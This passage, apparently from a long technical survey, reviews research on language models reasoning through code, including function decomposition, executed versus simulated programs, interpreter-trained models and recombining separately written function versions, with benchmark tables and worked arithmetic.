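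Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 70B on a letter-joining task with up to 90 words, comparing it with chains of thought sampled several times. The worked examples came from other tasks. Splitting the problem did not help with 10 words but did better with 20 or more. For 90 words, a batch of 100 problems took 5.8 hours with splitting and 21.3 hours with repeated chains of thought. In a second task, the model had to replace words with their lengths and reverse the list. There, splitting began to do better between five and seven words.

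### What a fresh context adds on its own

In most of these comparisons, the methods had different prompts or amounts of compute. Two studies from 2026 control for this by training copies of one small model on the same solutions. In one of them, *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), the copies reproduced an exact solver's search to decide whether the player to move can force a win at Go on a 4 × 4 board. One copy opened a new context for each position it examined and got back only "win" or "lose". Another kept the whole search in one transcript. On new positions, the copy with separate contexts reproduced 91.8% of searches in full, and the copy with one transcript reproduced 73.4%. On searches longer than any in training, the scores were 38.5% and 1.0%.

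They also proved that a model limited to a single transcript of *S* tokens can solve only problems that take at most about *S*² steps of computation. A model that can call itself can solve problems whose number of steps grows exponentially with *S*, using contexts of a length proportional to *S*. The proof concerns what a suitable Transformer could compute, but training may not find such a model, and the number of calls may be enormous.

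Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, isolated the effect of what the model sees by training two copies of a six-layer Transformer on the same worked solutions. One copy saw the whole transcript at every step, and the other saw only the current sub-problem. The task was to evaluate nested expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit of each result. The models did the calculations without an interpreter. The table shows the share of correct final answers by the length of the full solution, relative to the longest solution in training.

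| Length of solution | Current sub-problem only | Whole transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Within the range of the training data, the extra text did not reduce accuracy. Beyond it, the model with the whole transcript did about as well as guessing among ten digits. Yang and colleagues explain that in the training examples, a value elsewhere in the transcript may happen to match the right answer, and a model that can see the value may learn to copy it instead of working the answer out. The copying fails once the surrounding text changes. A model that sees only the sub-problem cannot learn to copy from the rest of the transcript.

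Lee and Kim had found that training on 8-digit multiplication did not carry over to 16 digits, even with recursion. The two results are probably compatible, because multiplying longer numbers makes the sub-problems longer, and Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row of their table to sub-problems longer than any in training.

These results come from tiny models on artificial tasks, and a large model trained on much of the internet may be less easily misled. But they show that solving parts of a problem in separate contexts can help even when no program is run, so some of the lead that a system such as FunCoder has over a chain of thought may come just from splitting the problem.

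### When splitting costs more than it gains

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also worked out when splitting can pay. Suppose the model splits a problem correctly with probability $\phi_d$, merges the answers correctly with probability $\phi_m$, and solves the *i*-th of *w* sub-problems with probability $\phi_i$. Then the chance of getting the whole problem right is

$$\phi_{\text{split}} = \phi_d \, \phi_m \, \phi_1 \phi_2 \cdots \phi_w$$

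The probability of solving a problem by splitting it is the product of the success rates for the split, each sub-problem and the merge. None of these rates can exceed 1, so splitting beats a direct attempt only if the split and merge together are more reliable than the direct attempt, and each sub-problem is too. If the model solves a problem directly 60% of the time, and splits and merges correctly 95% of the time each, two sub-problems each need a success rate of about 82% to break even, and three each need about 87%.

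Direct attempts at easy problems already leave little room for improvement, which may be why FunCoder gave GPT-4 no lead on the easiest MATH problems.

Small errors add up quickly in a verbal plan because the model must merge the answers at every level and for every input. At 90 words, the model split the letter-joining task correctly every time, merged correctly 81% of the time and solved the smallest pieces correctly 90% of the time, but it got only 11% of the full lists right. In a program, the parent function does the merging, so the model has to write the merge correctly only once, and the interpreter repeats it exactly for any number of words.

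### What words do better

A function needs defined inputs and a defined output. Someone who asks for "a better way to organise my notes" has given neither, and most of the work is finding out what they want. A model can do that in ordinary sentences, by proposing an interpretation and revising it, before it can write a function signature.

A task that requires judgement can be hard to split even when its function signature is easy to write. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise a book section by section, then to summarise the summaries until one was left. A function for this could have the signature `summarize(text: str) -> str`. However, later passages made little sense alone, so the researchers added the summaries of earlier passages to the input, which made the subtasks less independent. The final summaries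 matched human-written ones in quality for about 5% of books, and often left out important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions a woman called Laura and her breast cancer without indicating why she matters to the story. Whether a detail matters depends on the rest of the book, and the model does not have the full book when it summarises a section. Wu and colleagues considered it an open question how far natural tasks can be split.

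A step in a verbal plan is also easy to abandon. A model can write "try listing multiples instead", see that this leads nowhere and drop it a sentence later. A placeholder in FunCoder is harder to drop because its specification is fixed. *Recursive Language Models* (2025), which studies models that write code to call themselves on parts of a long input, found that these models often recover from a bad first split, but that the first split still matters for overall performance.

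Other problems depend on a single idea. The common factors of two numbers are exactly the factors of their greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both. For 12 and 18 it is 6, whose factors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12. For two 18-digit numbers, `find_factors` may have to try up to a billion candidates for each. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor in fewer than a hundred divisions, and then only that number, which is often much smaller, needs to be factored. A model that has created `find_factors` and `sum_common` can write both correctly without discovering this shortcut. It could not have created a placeholder for the shortcut either, because describing the function would require knowing the idea.

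One classic puzzle has no useful parts. It asks whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. They can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. Functions for placing dominoes and checking the board would lead to a long search instead of this argument. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues likewise note that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, do not split readily.

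None of this stops a model from reasoning in words first and writing signatures afterwards, when it knows what the parts should be.

### When the specification is wrong

Suppose the model misreads the common-factors problem and creates a placeholder function called `find_prime_factors`, described as "Find the different prime factors of x." It then writes a correct body, which returns 2 and 3 for both 12 and 18. `sum_common` correctly adds them, and the program returns 5 instead of 12. Each function does what its description requires and would pass any test based on that description, so rewriting either body cannot help. Only a test of the whole program can expose the mistake, and fixing it requires a different split or a new parent function.

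In the formula above, the probability of a correct split multiplies everything else, so if one split in five is wrong, the method's accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however good the functions are.

A specification can also leave out information needed to solve a sub-problem. In an example from Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, the model had to replace each word in a list with its length and reverse the result. It wrote the first sub-problem without the list of words, so the answer was a request for the words, and the second sub-problem had nothing to reverse. In the final step, the model solved the whole problem directly because the prompt contained the original question and allowed it to correct mistakes.

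In code, the equivalent is a placeholder such as `sum_common(xs)`, which receives only one of the two lists, so no function body can make it work. FunCoder's model can similarly ignore the child function when it rewrites the parent. In both cases the model solves the whole problem at once and gains nothing from splitting it. A signature can also omit data that several functions change in turn, and such data caused trouble for Parsel.

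### Longer chains of calls

Splitting a program into more functions also creates longer chains of calls for anyone following it. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow code without running it. Ten model configurations, including versions of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, received a function and the functions it calls, and had to predict either the output from the input or an input that would produce a given output. The researchers counted the functions in each problem. The common-factors program would have three.

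On average, the problems models got wrong had longer chains of calls than those they got right. In further tests, models had to predict the values that loops go through and which branches a program takes. The correlation between chain length and success was −0.61 for loops and −0.47 for branches, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

These are correlations, because the researchers did not vary chain length while holding the rest of the code constant. Long chains came mostly from real software projects, which also have more deeply nested conditions and more complicated data. Average accuracy at predicting outputs fell from 72.3% to 36.1% on code that was more complex by several such measures, and chain length may account for only part of that drop.

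The finding limits the placeholder method less than it might seem to, because an interpreter runs the finished program. In one of the study's examples, Gemini 3 Pro had to predict the output of a function that returns "not a number" if an input is not a number. The model treated such a value as finite, skipped the rest of the condition and gave the wrong output. An interpreter would have evaluated the whole condition, however long the chain.

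The limit does apply wherever the model has to read code. When FunCoder's model rewrites a parent, it has to understand the children it is about to call. The input leaves out the children's own children, which keeps the chain short but means the model has to rely on their descriptions. Finding the cause of a wrong result can take more reading, because the fault may be several calls down. Running each function alone avoids much of this work. A precise specification also helps, because a reader who knows that `find_factors` returns a list of pairs can use it without tracing its loop.

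## Does the gain come from writing code or from running it?

In PAL and Program of Thoughts, which did better than reasoning in words, the model wrote its steps in Python and an interpreter computed the result. Separating the effects of these two changes requires a third condition, in which the model writes a program and works out its output itself.

### The same program, simulated and run

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares three conditions. In the first, the model reasons in ordinary language and may not use code. In the second, it writes a Python function and traces it in words to reach an answer. For example, to find the common factors of 12 and 18, it would write `find_factors` and then go through the loop itself, noting that 1 divides 12, that 2 does, and so on. In the third, Python runs that same function.

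The model carries out every step itself in the first two conditions, so they differ only in notation. Simulated and executed code use the same program, and the only difference is whether the model or an interpreter runs it.

The experiment covered 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, string matching, graph problems and hard optimisation problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Six models attempted each of 1,113 problems with three random seeds, for 20,034 comparisons in all. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral.

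Reasoning in words gave the right answer 17.21% of the time, simulated code 17.37% and executed code 48.84%. The 95% confidence interval for simulated code's gain over words is −0.30 to +0.61 points, so writing the reasoning as code made at most a tiny difference on these tasks. Running the code added 31.47 points over simulating it. The pattern was the same for every model, with execution adding between 23 and 37 points.

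The gain varied considerably by task type. The table groups tasks by how quickly the number of steps grows with input size, *n*, and gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Tasks | Problems | Words | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (fixed number of steps) | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Steps grow with log *n* | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| Steps grow with *n* | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
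| Steps grow with *n*² | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| Steps grow with *n* log *n*, *n*² log *n* or *n*³ | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard optimisation (no fast method known) | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

The largest gain was on the optimisation problems. The Python environment included PuLP, a library that solves such problems, which probably explains part of the gain. A program can run the whole search with one line that calls the library, but a model simulating that line has to do the search itself.

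The row of zeros is odd because it includes sorting, and current models routinely write correct sorting programs. Even executed code scored zero, which suggests that the way those tasks' answers are stated or scored caused every model to fail. The zeros lower all three averages equally, so they don't affect the comparison.

### Where the 31 points come from

The gap between simulated and executed accuracy is easy to calculate because both sets of answers come from the same programs. The accuracy of executed code is *c*, the share of programs that return the right answer when Python runs them.

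A simulated answer can be right in two ways. Either the program is correct and the model traces it correctly, or the program is faulty and the model arrives at the right answer anyway. Let *e* be the chance that the model gets a correct program's result wrong, and *r* the chance that it gives the right answer despite a faulty program. The accuracy of simulated code is

$$c(1-e) + (1-c)\,r$$

Subtracting this from *c* gives the advantage of running the code:

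$$c\,e - (1-c)\,r$$

Tong and colleagues found that only execution succeeded in 33.08% of all attempts (the first term) and only simulation succeeded in 1.61% (the second). The difference is the 31.47 points.

Correct programs made up 48.84% of the total (*c*). The models simulated a correct program and got the wrong result in 33.08% of all cases, so *e* is 33.08/48.84, or about 68%. When the program was faulty, they still found the right answer about 3% of the time. For simulation to match execution, they would have had to find the right answer for about 65% of the faulty programs.

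Even the 3% may overstate the models' ability to notice a bug and work around it, because a model can ignore its program and answer directly from the question, and some programs fail only because they exceed the time limit.

Of the programs that failed when run, 70% finished without a Python error but returned a wrong answer, as happened with the mix-up between pairs and numbers in the common-factors program. The rest had a syntax error, crashed or ran out of time.

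### Newer models and the limits of the test

The six models in the main experiment are small or old by the standards of late 2026. In an appendix, Tong and colleagues report a smaller check with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 350 problems:

| Model | Words | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (42.6%) | 145 of 350 (41.4%) | 175 of 324 (54.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (52.7%) | 116 of 158 (73.4%) | 107 of 138 (77.5%) |

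The pattern holds for GPT-5.4, but the gain from execution is 13 points instead of 31. If the 26 missing attempts count as failures, the gain is still about 9 points.

The Opus figures are much harder to interpret. More than half of the attempts are missing from both code conditions, apparently because the scoring software could not use them. If the missing attempts are ignored, Opus did far better simulating code than reasoning in words, which contradicts the main result. Counting them as failures completely reverses the order, with 50% for words, 33% for simulated code and 31% for executed code. These figures therefore don't support any conclusion about the strongest models.

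The formula predicts that the gap will shrink as models improve, since *e* falls as a model gets better at following programs. Researchers can also train this skill directly. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes recording the line-by-line execution of about 30 million functions and using a language model to explain the recordings in plain language. The model being trained learns from these explanations, then practises predicting outputs.

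The evidence that code and words carry the same information is weaker than the evidence about execution. Tong and colleagues translated each program into prose and gave the model the question with either this translation or its own original reasoning. In the main test, the results did not differ significantly. But in a closer test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 55.7% with the original reasoning and between 42.4% and 50.0% with the translations, depending on how many examples the translator had seen. Either the programs lacked some of the information in the original reasoning, or the translator lost it.

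They also prove that, in a simple linear model, code can't be a worse representation than words. But the proof assumes most of what one would want to find out: that both contain the same essential information and that words add only irrelevant variation. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail, and that their tasks all have checkable answers and run reliably in Python. Results may differ for open-ended or vaguely specified work.

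### Why simulation gets expensive

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a reason to expect some gap between running a program and simulating it in words, however good models become. A loop such as the one in `find_factors` stays the same length however many rounds it runs, while a simulation in words grows with every round. So for any limit on length, some problems are large enough that the program fits but the simulation does not.

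This proves that such problems exist, but not how often they come up. Lin and Xu looked for evidence with Qwen3-8B on 512 of the hardest problems in a competition-mathematics collection. They trained it to use a Python interpreter and compared it with the original model, allowing 256 attempts per problem. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the trained model and 1.8% only by the original. Because only one of the two models had the extra training, the gain can't all be attributed to the interpreter.

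More surprisingly, the interpreter also helps on problems that do not look computational. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each problem by how far its solution relies on standard algorithms rather than mathematical insight. Even in the group least suited to algorithms, the model with the interpreter was about 9 points ahead. It used code there to try small cases and test guesses. However, *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compares four types of mathematics problem and reports minimal improvement on geometry.

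### Reasoning in code that runs

If notation adds nothing, it should not matter much how a model divides its reasoning between text and code. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, argue that it does matter. Most systems that give a model an interpreter use tool-integrated reasoning, which alternates between text and code. Hwang and colleagues make three criticisms of it:

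1. The model often finishes its derivation in words and runs code only to confirm the answer, so the interpreter computes nothing new.
2. Mistakes made in words end up in the code as fixed values. A model might list the factors of 12 as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12, forgetting 6, and then run `sum({1, 2, 3, 4, 12} & {1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 18})`. Python correctly adds the shared numbers and returns 6, though the answer is 12.
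3. The text describes an algorithm step by step and the code then repeats it, so the model does the same job twice.

An alternative, THINC, lets the model start with one short plan in words. The model then writes only code blocks, each of which can build on the outputs of earlier ones, and takes its answer from the final output.

To train models to work this way, researchers had a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, solve problems in the THINC format. They kept 12,200 solutions that were correct, ran without errors, had at least three code blocks and spent less than half their length on the plan. Two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, first learned to imitate these solutions and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

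Imitation alone made both models much worse. Across five sets of competition problems, the 4B model fell from 65.0% to 48.1% and the 1.7B model from 32.2% to 18.1%. Reinforcement learning then raised them to 78.1% and 42.8%. Hwang and colleagues expected the fall, because imitation teaches the format but not how to solve problems with it. The models were already reasoning in executed code after imitation, so the format and the interpreter were not enough without practice in using them.

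The best comparison for the format is ASTER-4B, another group's system that starts from the same base model and alternates between text and code. It averaged 73.8%, about 4 points below THINC-4B, while making more interpreter calls (11.1 per problem against 6.1) and writing slightly longer answers. THINC-4B's lead is uncertain because the margin of error on each average is more than 4 points. Most of the lead comes from two of the five sets, the 2024 and 2026 editions of AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. On the other three, the gap was 1 to 2 points. Different teams also trained the two systems, so the format may not be the only difference.

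### Whether the two studies conflict

Hwang and colleagues describe code as the reasoner, while Tong and colleagues find that reasoning in code is no better than reasoning in words. These claims could both be true, because the experiments vary different things. Python runs every block that THINC writes, and Hwang and colleagues never test the model without an interpreter. Their comparison with ASTER tests how much work to leave in words when an interpreter is available. Tong and colleagues remove the interpreter and find that the advantage of code disappears. If executed code is reliable and calculation in words is not, then moving calculation out of the text, as THINC does, should help.

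In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained TRICE-4B, from the same base as THINC-4B and ASTER-4B, to alternate between text and code. They then tested it with and without the interpreter, a comparison that THINC lacks. The table gives the percentage correct on three problem sets that both papers used. HMMT is a university-run contest for high-school students, and BeyondAIME is a harder set in the style of AIME. Hwang and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens per problem, and Cheng and colleagues allowed 80,000.

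| Model | Token limit | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, words only | 32,000 | 73.1 | 50.2 | 45.8 |
| ASTER-4B | 32,000 | 84.6 | 73.1 | 54.0 |
| THINC-4B | 32,000 | 85.8 | 74.0 | 56.1 |
| Base model, words only | 80,000 | 82.5 | 68.8 | 54.3 |
| TRICE-4B without interpreter | 80,000 | 79.2 | 71.3 | 58.5 |
| TRICE-4B with interpreter | 80,000 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 71.3 |

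Removing the interpreter lowered TRICE-4B's scores by 13 to 18 points, leaving it close to the base model. Both rows use the same model, so this result, on much harder problems, agrees with the three-condition experiment. A model trained to use an interpreter may do badly without one, but Cheng and colleagues had mixed text-only solutions into the training data to prevent that.

The table also weakens the case against alternating text and code. TRICE-4B alternates and has the highest scores, though some of its lead comes from the longer limit, which alone raises the base model's scores by 8 to 19 points. Compared with the base model under the same limit, THINC-4B gained 13, 24 and 10 points on the three sets and TRICE-4B gained 14, 18 and 17, so neither arrangement is clearly better.

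Lin and Xu had already found that using code earlier and more often does not necessarily help. When they adjusted training to reward early calls, the model made its first call about 1,000 tokens into the solution instead of about 4,000, and calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change.

THINC also keeps some verbal reasoning. The instructions tell the model to put its reasoning in comments, which are notes inside a program that the interpreter skips. One of the worked examples asks for the smallest *k* such that, if no colour covers more than 104 cells of a 100 × 100 grid, some strip of *k* cells must contain three colours. The code confirms that colouring the grid in 10 × 10 blocks avoids such a strip for *k* = 11, and that no colouring in rectangular blocks avoids one for *k* = 12. Its answer of 12 is correct, but the code never checks colourings that are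 not made of rectangular blocks. Hwang and colleagues report that 99.2% of THINC-4B's final answers appear somewhere in the interpreter's output, so the model rarely makes up its final number, though the argument for computing that number may still be verbal.

### Having an interpreter and using it

In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, the software ran every program automatically. When a model has to decide whether to call an interpreter, having access to one often does not help.

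Hwang and colleagues gave their untrained base models a prompt for using Python, and average scores fell from 65.0% to 62.6% for the 4B model and from 32.2% to 29.8% for the 1.7B model. These drops are within the margin of error, but there was no gain. Cheng and colleagues saw the same with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, whose score on BeyondAIME fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. The model made no Python calls in the attempts they measured, so bad programs can't explain the drop. The prompt itself must have disturbed the model's reasoning.

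Cheng and colleagues found the reverse problem when they trained the 4B model only on solutions that used tools. Without an interpreter, its accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It kept writing programs and, without being asked to simulate them, made up their outputs and reasoned from those. It reached the length limit on 44% of its attempts.

A few good examples can be enough to teach a model when to use code. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) gave four ordinary models an interpreter and compared them with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The eight tasks ranged from logic puzzles to fixing typos. The interpreter alone raised the ordinary models' average accuracy only from 46.6% to 48.3%. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.9% on AIME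 but fell on typos, reading comprehension and an arithmetic puzzle.

They then let each model attempt five practice problems per task and put two of its solutions in the prompt, choosing those that most helped it solve the other practice problems. The average rose to 66.5%, against 61.9% for the reasoning models, which had neither examples nor an interpreter. Three of the four models beat their reasoning counterparts while using fewer tokens. On AIME, the reasoning models stayed far ahead, at 71.8% against 48.8%.

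Examples without code gave a much smaller gain. DeepSeek V3 averaged 44.7% with a plain chain of thought, 50.1% with examples of verbal reasoning, and 70.1% with examples and an interpreter. Most of the gain therefore required both the interpreter and the examples. The gain also did not depend on using code for everything. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about 80% of its reasoning in code on logic puzzles, about 20% on AIME, and hardly any on reading comprehension.

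### Execution as computation and execution as checking

Running code can serve two purposes. One is computation, where the output is something the model needs but does not yet have, such as the list that `find_factors(12)` returns. The other is checking, where the model already has an answer and runs code to decide whether to keep it, as with `assert sum_common_factors(12, 18) == 12`. The three-condition experiment measures only computation. Each program ran once, and the model could not correct anything because it never saw the result.

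Hwang and colleagues' own example of THINC shows both. The problem is to count the integers up to 100 that equal *a* + *b* + *ab* for two different positive integers *a* and *b*. The model's plan rewrites the expression as (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) − 1. The first code block tries all the pairs and prints 70, which is correct. The next four blocks tighten the loop, count odd and even values, recount using the factored form and list the 30 numbers left out. None of them changes the answer. The first of the three criticisms was that other systems use code only to confirm an answer they already have. Four of the five blocks here do the same, although the answer they confirm also came from a program.

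A check is useful only if it can fail, and Cheng and colleagues give an example of one that could not. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was counting arrangements, treating symmetric ones as the same. Its derivation in words gave 2420 / 32, or 75.625, which had to be wrong because a count must be a whole number. The model then ran one program with the same mistaken assumptions entered as constants. The program rounded the division down to 75, and the model gave that as its answer. TRICE-30B computed the pieces of the same formula in code as it went along and reached the correct answer, 88.

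Checks work better when they test something the model did not use to produce the answer. One task in Zhang and colleagues' study is to write a paragraph whose sentences end with specified words. A program can't write a good paragraph, so the model drafts it in ordinary language. A few lines of Python can then compare the last word of each sentence with the list, and in one example this caught a mistake, which the model then fixed. With examples and an interpreter, DeepSeek V3 went from 33.3% to 77.9% on this set of tasks, a gain that faster arithmetic can't explain. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, scored 41.0%.

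In mathematics, models seem to use code mainly for computation. Cheng and colleagues had a language model label the main purpose of the code in each problem that TRICE-30B solved. Most often, the code worked out small cases to find a pattern or searched through many combinations, and both uses give the model information it did not have before. Exact arithmetic was less common.

Running code also reveals some errors by crashing. Hwang and colleagues looked at attempts in which the first few code blocks all crashed. After three crashes in a row, THINC-4B still reached the right answer at least 64% of the time, while ASTER-4B did so 52.1% of the time after a single crash. After five crashes, the rates were 33.3% for THINC-4B and 18.5% for ASTER-4B. Much of this ability to recover comes from reinforcement learning, since the training examples contained no crashes.

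### Words before the code

THINC keeps a short plan in words, and most systems let the model reason at some length before it writes code. Whether this helps depends on how good the reasoning is and how hard the problem is.

In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on six sets of Python problems. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question lowered average pass@1 from about 54% to 52%. They read some of the output and found that the reasoning often introduced false logic or ruled out valid solutions.

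Plans did better, averaging 57.6%, but GPT-5 mini wrote them, so the weaker models had help from a stronger one. GPT-3.5 gained about 9 points from these plans and GPT-5 about 1. Long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.9%, slightly more than the plans, but was roughly ten times as long. None of this made much difference on MBPP, the set of basic exercises, but on a set of harder problems a plan raised GPT-3.5's score from 23.8% to 52.4%.

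A cleaner test is to switch one model's own reasoning on and off, as Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) did in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* with Qwen3-32B. Two of their three benchmarks suit placeholder functions well, because each problem asks for one function and then for a harder one that has to call it. On the benchmark built from HumanEval, reasoning raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 76.5%, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of five runs. On the one built from MBPP, pass@1 rose from 68.1% to 69.5%, which could be chance, and the model typically used more than 2,000 reasoning tokens per problem. The third benchmark consists of real bugs in open-source projects, and reasoning raised the share fixed from 3.5% to 7.9%.

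Much of the reasoning was unnecessary. For one problem, finding the two closest numbers in a list, the model wrote 7,430 tokens before giving a 12-line function that already appeared in full in its reasoning. When Huang and colleagues cut each piece of reasoning in half and had the model write its answer from the first half, accuracy did not fall significantly for any model or benchmark.

Longer reasoning can also lower scores. *IndustryCode* (2026), a benchmark of industrial programming problems, compares models with and without a thinking mode. The models that benefited gained an average of 4.7 points on sub-problems and 7.65 on whole problems. Others did worse because they wrote needlessly complicated programs with more syntax errors, or mixed their reasoning into the final code so that it no longer ran.

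## Writing several versions of each function and recombining them

A model that fails at a problem once may solve it on a later attempt, so one way to use more compute is to have it write several programs and keep one that passes a test. If the model instead writes several versions of each function separately, they can be recombined into many more programs for the same amount of writing. For example, if a program has three functions and the model writes eight versions of each, any version of one function can go with any version of the others, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 programs. Writing eight whole programs would also take 24 function versions but would give only eight programs to choose from.

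### The arithmetic

If each version of a function has a 30% chance of being right and a program needs all three functions to be right, a whole program works 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight programs works is about 20%.

With recombination, the model needs only one right version of each function, and the right versions can come from different attempts. All eight versions of a function are wrong about 6% of the time (0.7 to the power 8), so each function has a right version 94% of the time. All three do 84% of the time. For *n* functions, *k* versions and a chance *p* that a version is right, the two probabilities are

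$$\text{whole programs: } 1-(1-p^n)^k \qquad\qquad \text{recombination: } \left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^n$$

The gap widens as programs get longer. This table keeps the eight versions and the 30%:

| Functions | Pieces of writing | Possible programs | One of eight whole programs works | One of the combinations works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 24 | 512 | 20% | 84% |
| 6 | 48 | 262,144 | 0.6% | 70% |
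| 10 | 80 | about 1 billion | 0.005% | 55% |

The 512 programs share functions, so they are less useful than 512 separately written ones. If all eight versions of one function are wrong, all 512 programs fail. Writing about 66 whole programs separately would give the same 84% chance of getting a correct one, but it would require writing nearly 200 functions instead of 24.

The comparison assumes that a function is as easy to write inside a whole program as on its own. *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that writing it inside a whole program is often harder. When Llama 3 8B was given pairs of coding problems, it typically did worse at solving both in one context than at solving them separately. Writing functions separately stops the model from adapting them to each other, but recombination can make up for a large drop in accuracy. Even if separate writing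 cut the chance that a version of a function is right from 30% to 10%, the 24 pieces would do about as well as eight whole programs in which each function had a 30% chance of being right.

A test for each function shortens the search further, because the model can rewrite one function until it passes and then move on. If each version has a 30% chance of being correct, this takes 3.3 versions per function on average, or 10 for all three functions. Rewriting the whole program until it works takes 37 programs on average, or 111 function versions. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) makes the same argument for a system that designs new model architectures, where retrying each step separately reduces the expected number of attempts exponentially.

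### When versions fail together

The 84% depends on the versions being independent, so that one wrong version does not make the next more likely to be wrong. But a model often repeats its mistakes. Suppose it can never write half of the functions correctly, and gets the other half right 60% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the model is able to write all three functions only one time in eight. Recombination then succeeds 12.5% of the time and eight whole programs 11%, so almost all of the advantage is gone, and writing more versions would not restore it.

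An unclear specification can cause this. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, but used AI coding agents instead of people. Two or more of the 48 versions that passed an initial screening failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A vague description of a placeholder function could mislead all eight of its versions in the same way.

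Versions from a single model are especially alike. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems and simulated majority votes among the programs. Voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions. These figures are for whole programs, and the loss for recombined functions may differ, but versions of a function also usually come from one model and one description.

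Functions also have to fit together, which they did not when `find_factors` returned pairs to a parent that expected numbers. Recombination can help, because at least one of eight versions of `find_factors` may well return plain numbers. To check how often functions fit together, Decugis and colleagues took 20 decompositions that had produced at least one working program, with four versions of each function, and ran every combination. Of the 893 programs made up entirely of functions that appeared in some working program, 859 worked. Mismatches may be more common in decompositions that never produced a working program, which this test left out.

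### When the check accepts a wrong program

On average, about 14 of the 512 programs would be correct. A program picked at random would still work only 2.7% of the time, the same as a single attempt, so recombination helps only if there is a way to identify a correct one.

A weak test also lets wrong programs through. If it passes one wrong program in 50, about 10 will pass along with the 14 right ones. The risk is greatest when no right program exists. With eight wrong programs, the chance that at least one passes is about 15%. With 512, at least one is almost certain to pass if each passes or fails independently, and the system will then return a wrong program instead of reporting that it found no right one.

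Tests for contest problems are often weak. *Codehacks* (2025) describes an earlier study that ran extra random tests on accepted solutions to 939 problems and found incorrect solutions for 43.1% of the problems. In *OJBench* (2025), the scores of all the models fell as the researchers added tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) measures the weakness of a set of tests directly by running it on 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. Where no reliable tests exist, a system has to choose among versions of a function in some other way, such as by functional consensus in FunCoder.

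### Parsel's outlines

Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Parsel*, built a system around this kind of search. The model first writes an outline in a small language, also called Parsel, that is mostly plain English. An outline for the common-factors problem might be:

```
sum_common_factors(a, b): Add up every factor that a and b share.
12, 18 -> 12
    find_factors(x): Return a list of the factors of x.
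    12 -> [1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12]
    sum_common(xs, ys): Add up the numbers that appear in both lists.
    [1, 2, 5], [2, 5, 7] -> 7
```

A line with a colon describes a function, and a line with an arrow is a test that gives inputs and the expected output. Indentation shows which functions a parent can call. A line can also be just the name of a function described elsewhere, which lets two parents share a child or a function call itself.

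For contest problems, GPT-3 proposed an algorithm in words and explained why it was correct. Codex, given three examples of the outline format, then translated this plan into an outline and wrote the versions of each function. GPT-4 needed only a short explanation of the format.

When the model writes a parent, its input includes the children's names and descriptions but not their code. For `sum_common_factors`, the input would look like this:

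```python
# Description: Return a list of the factors of x.
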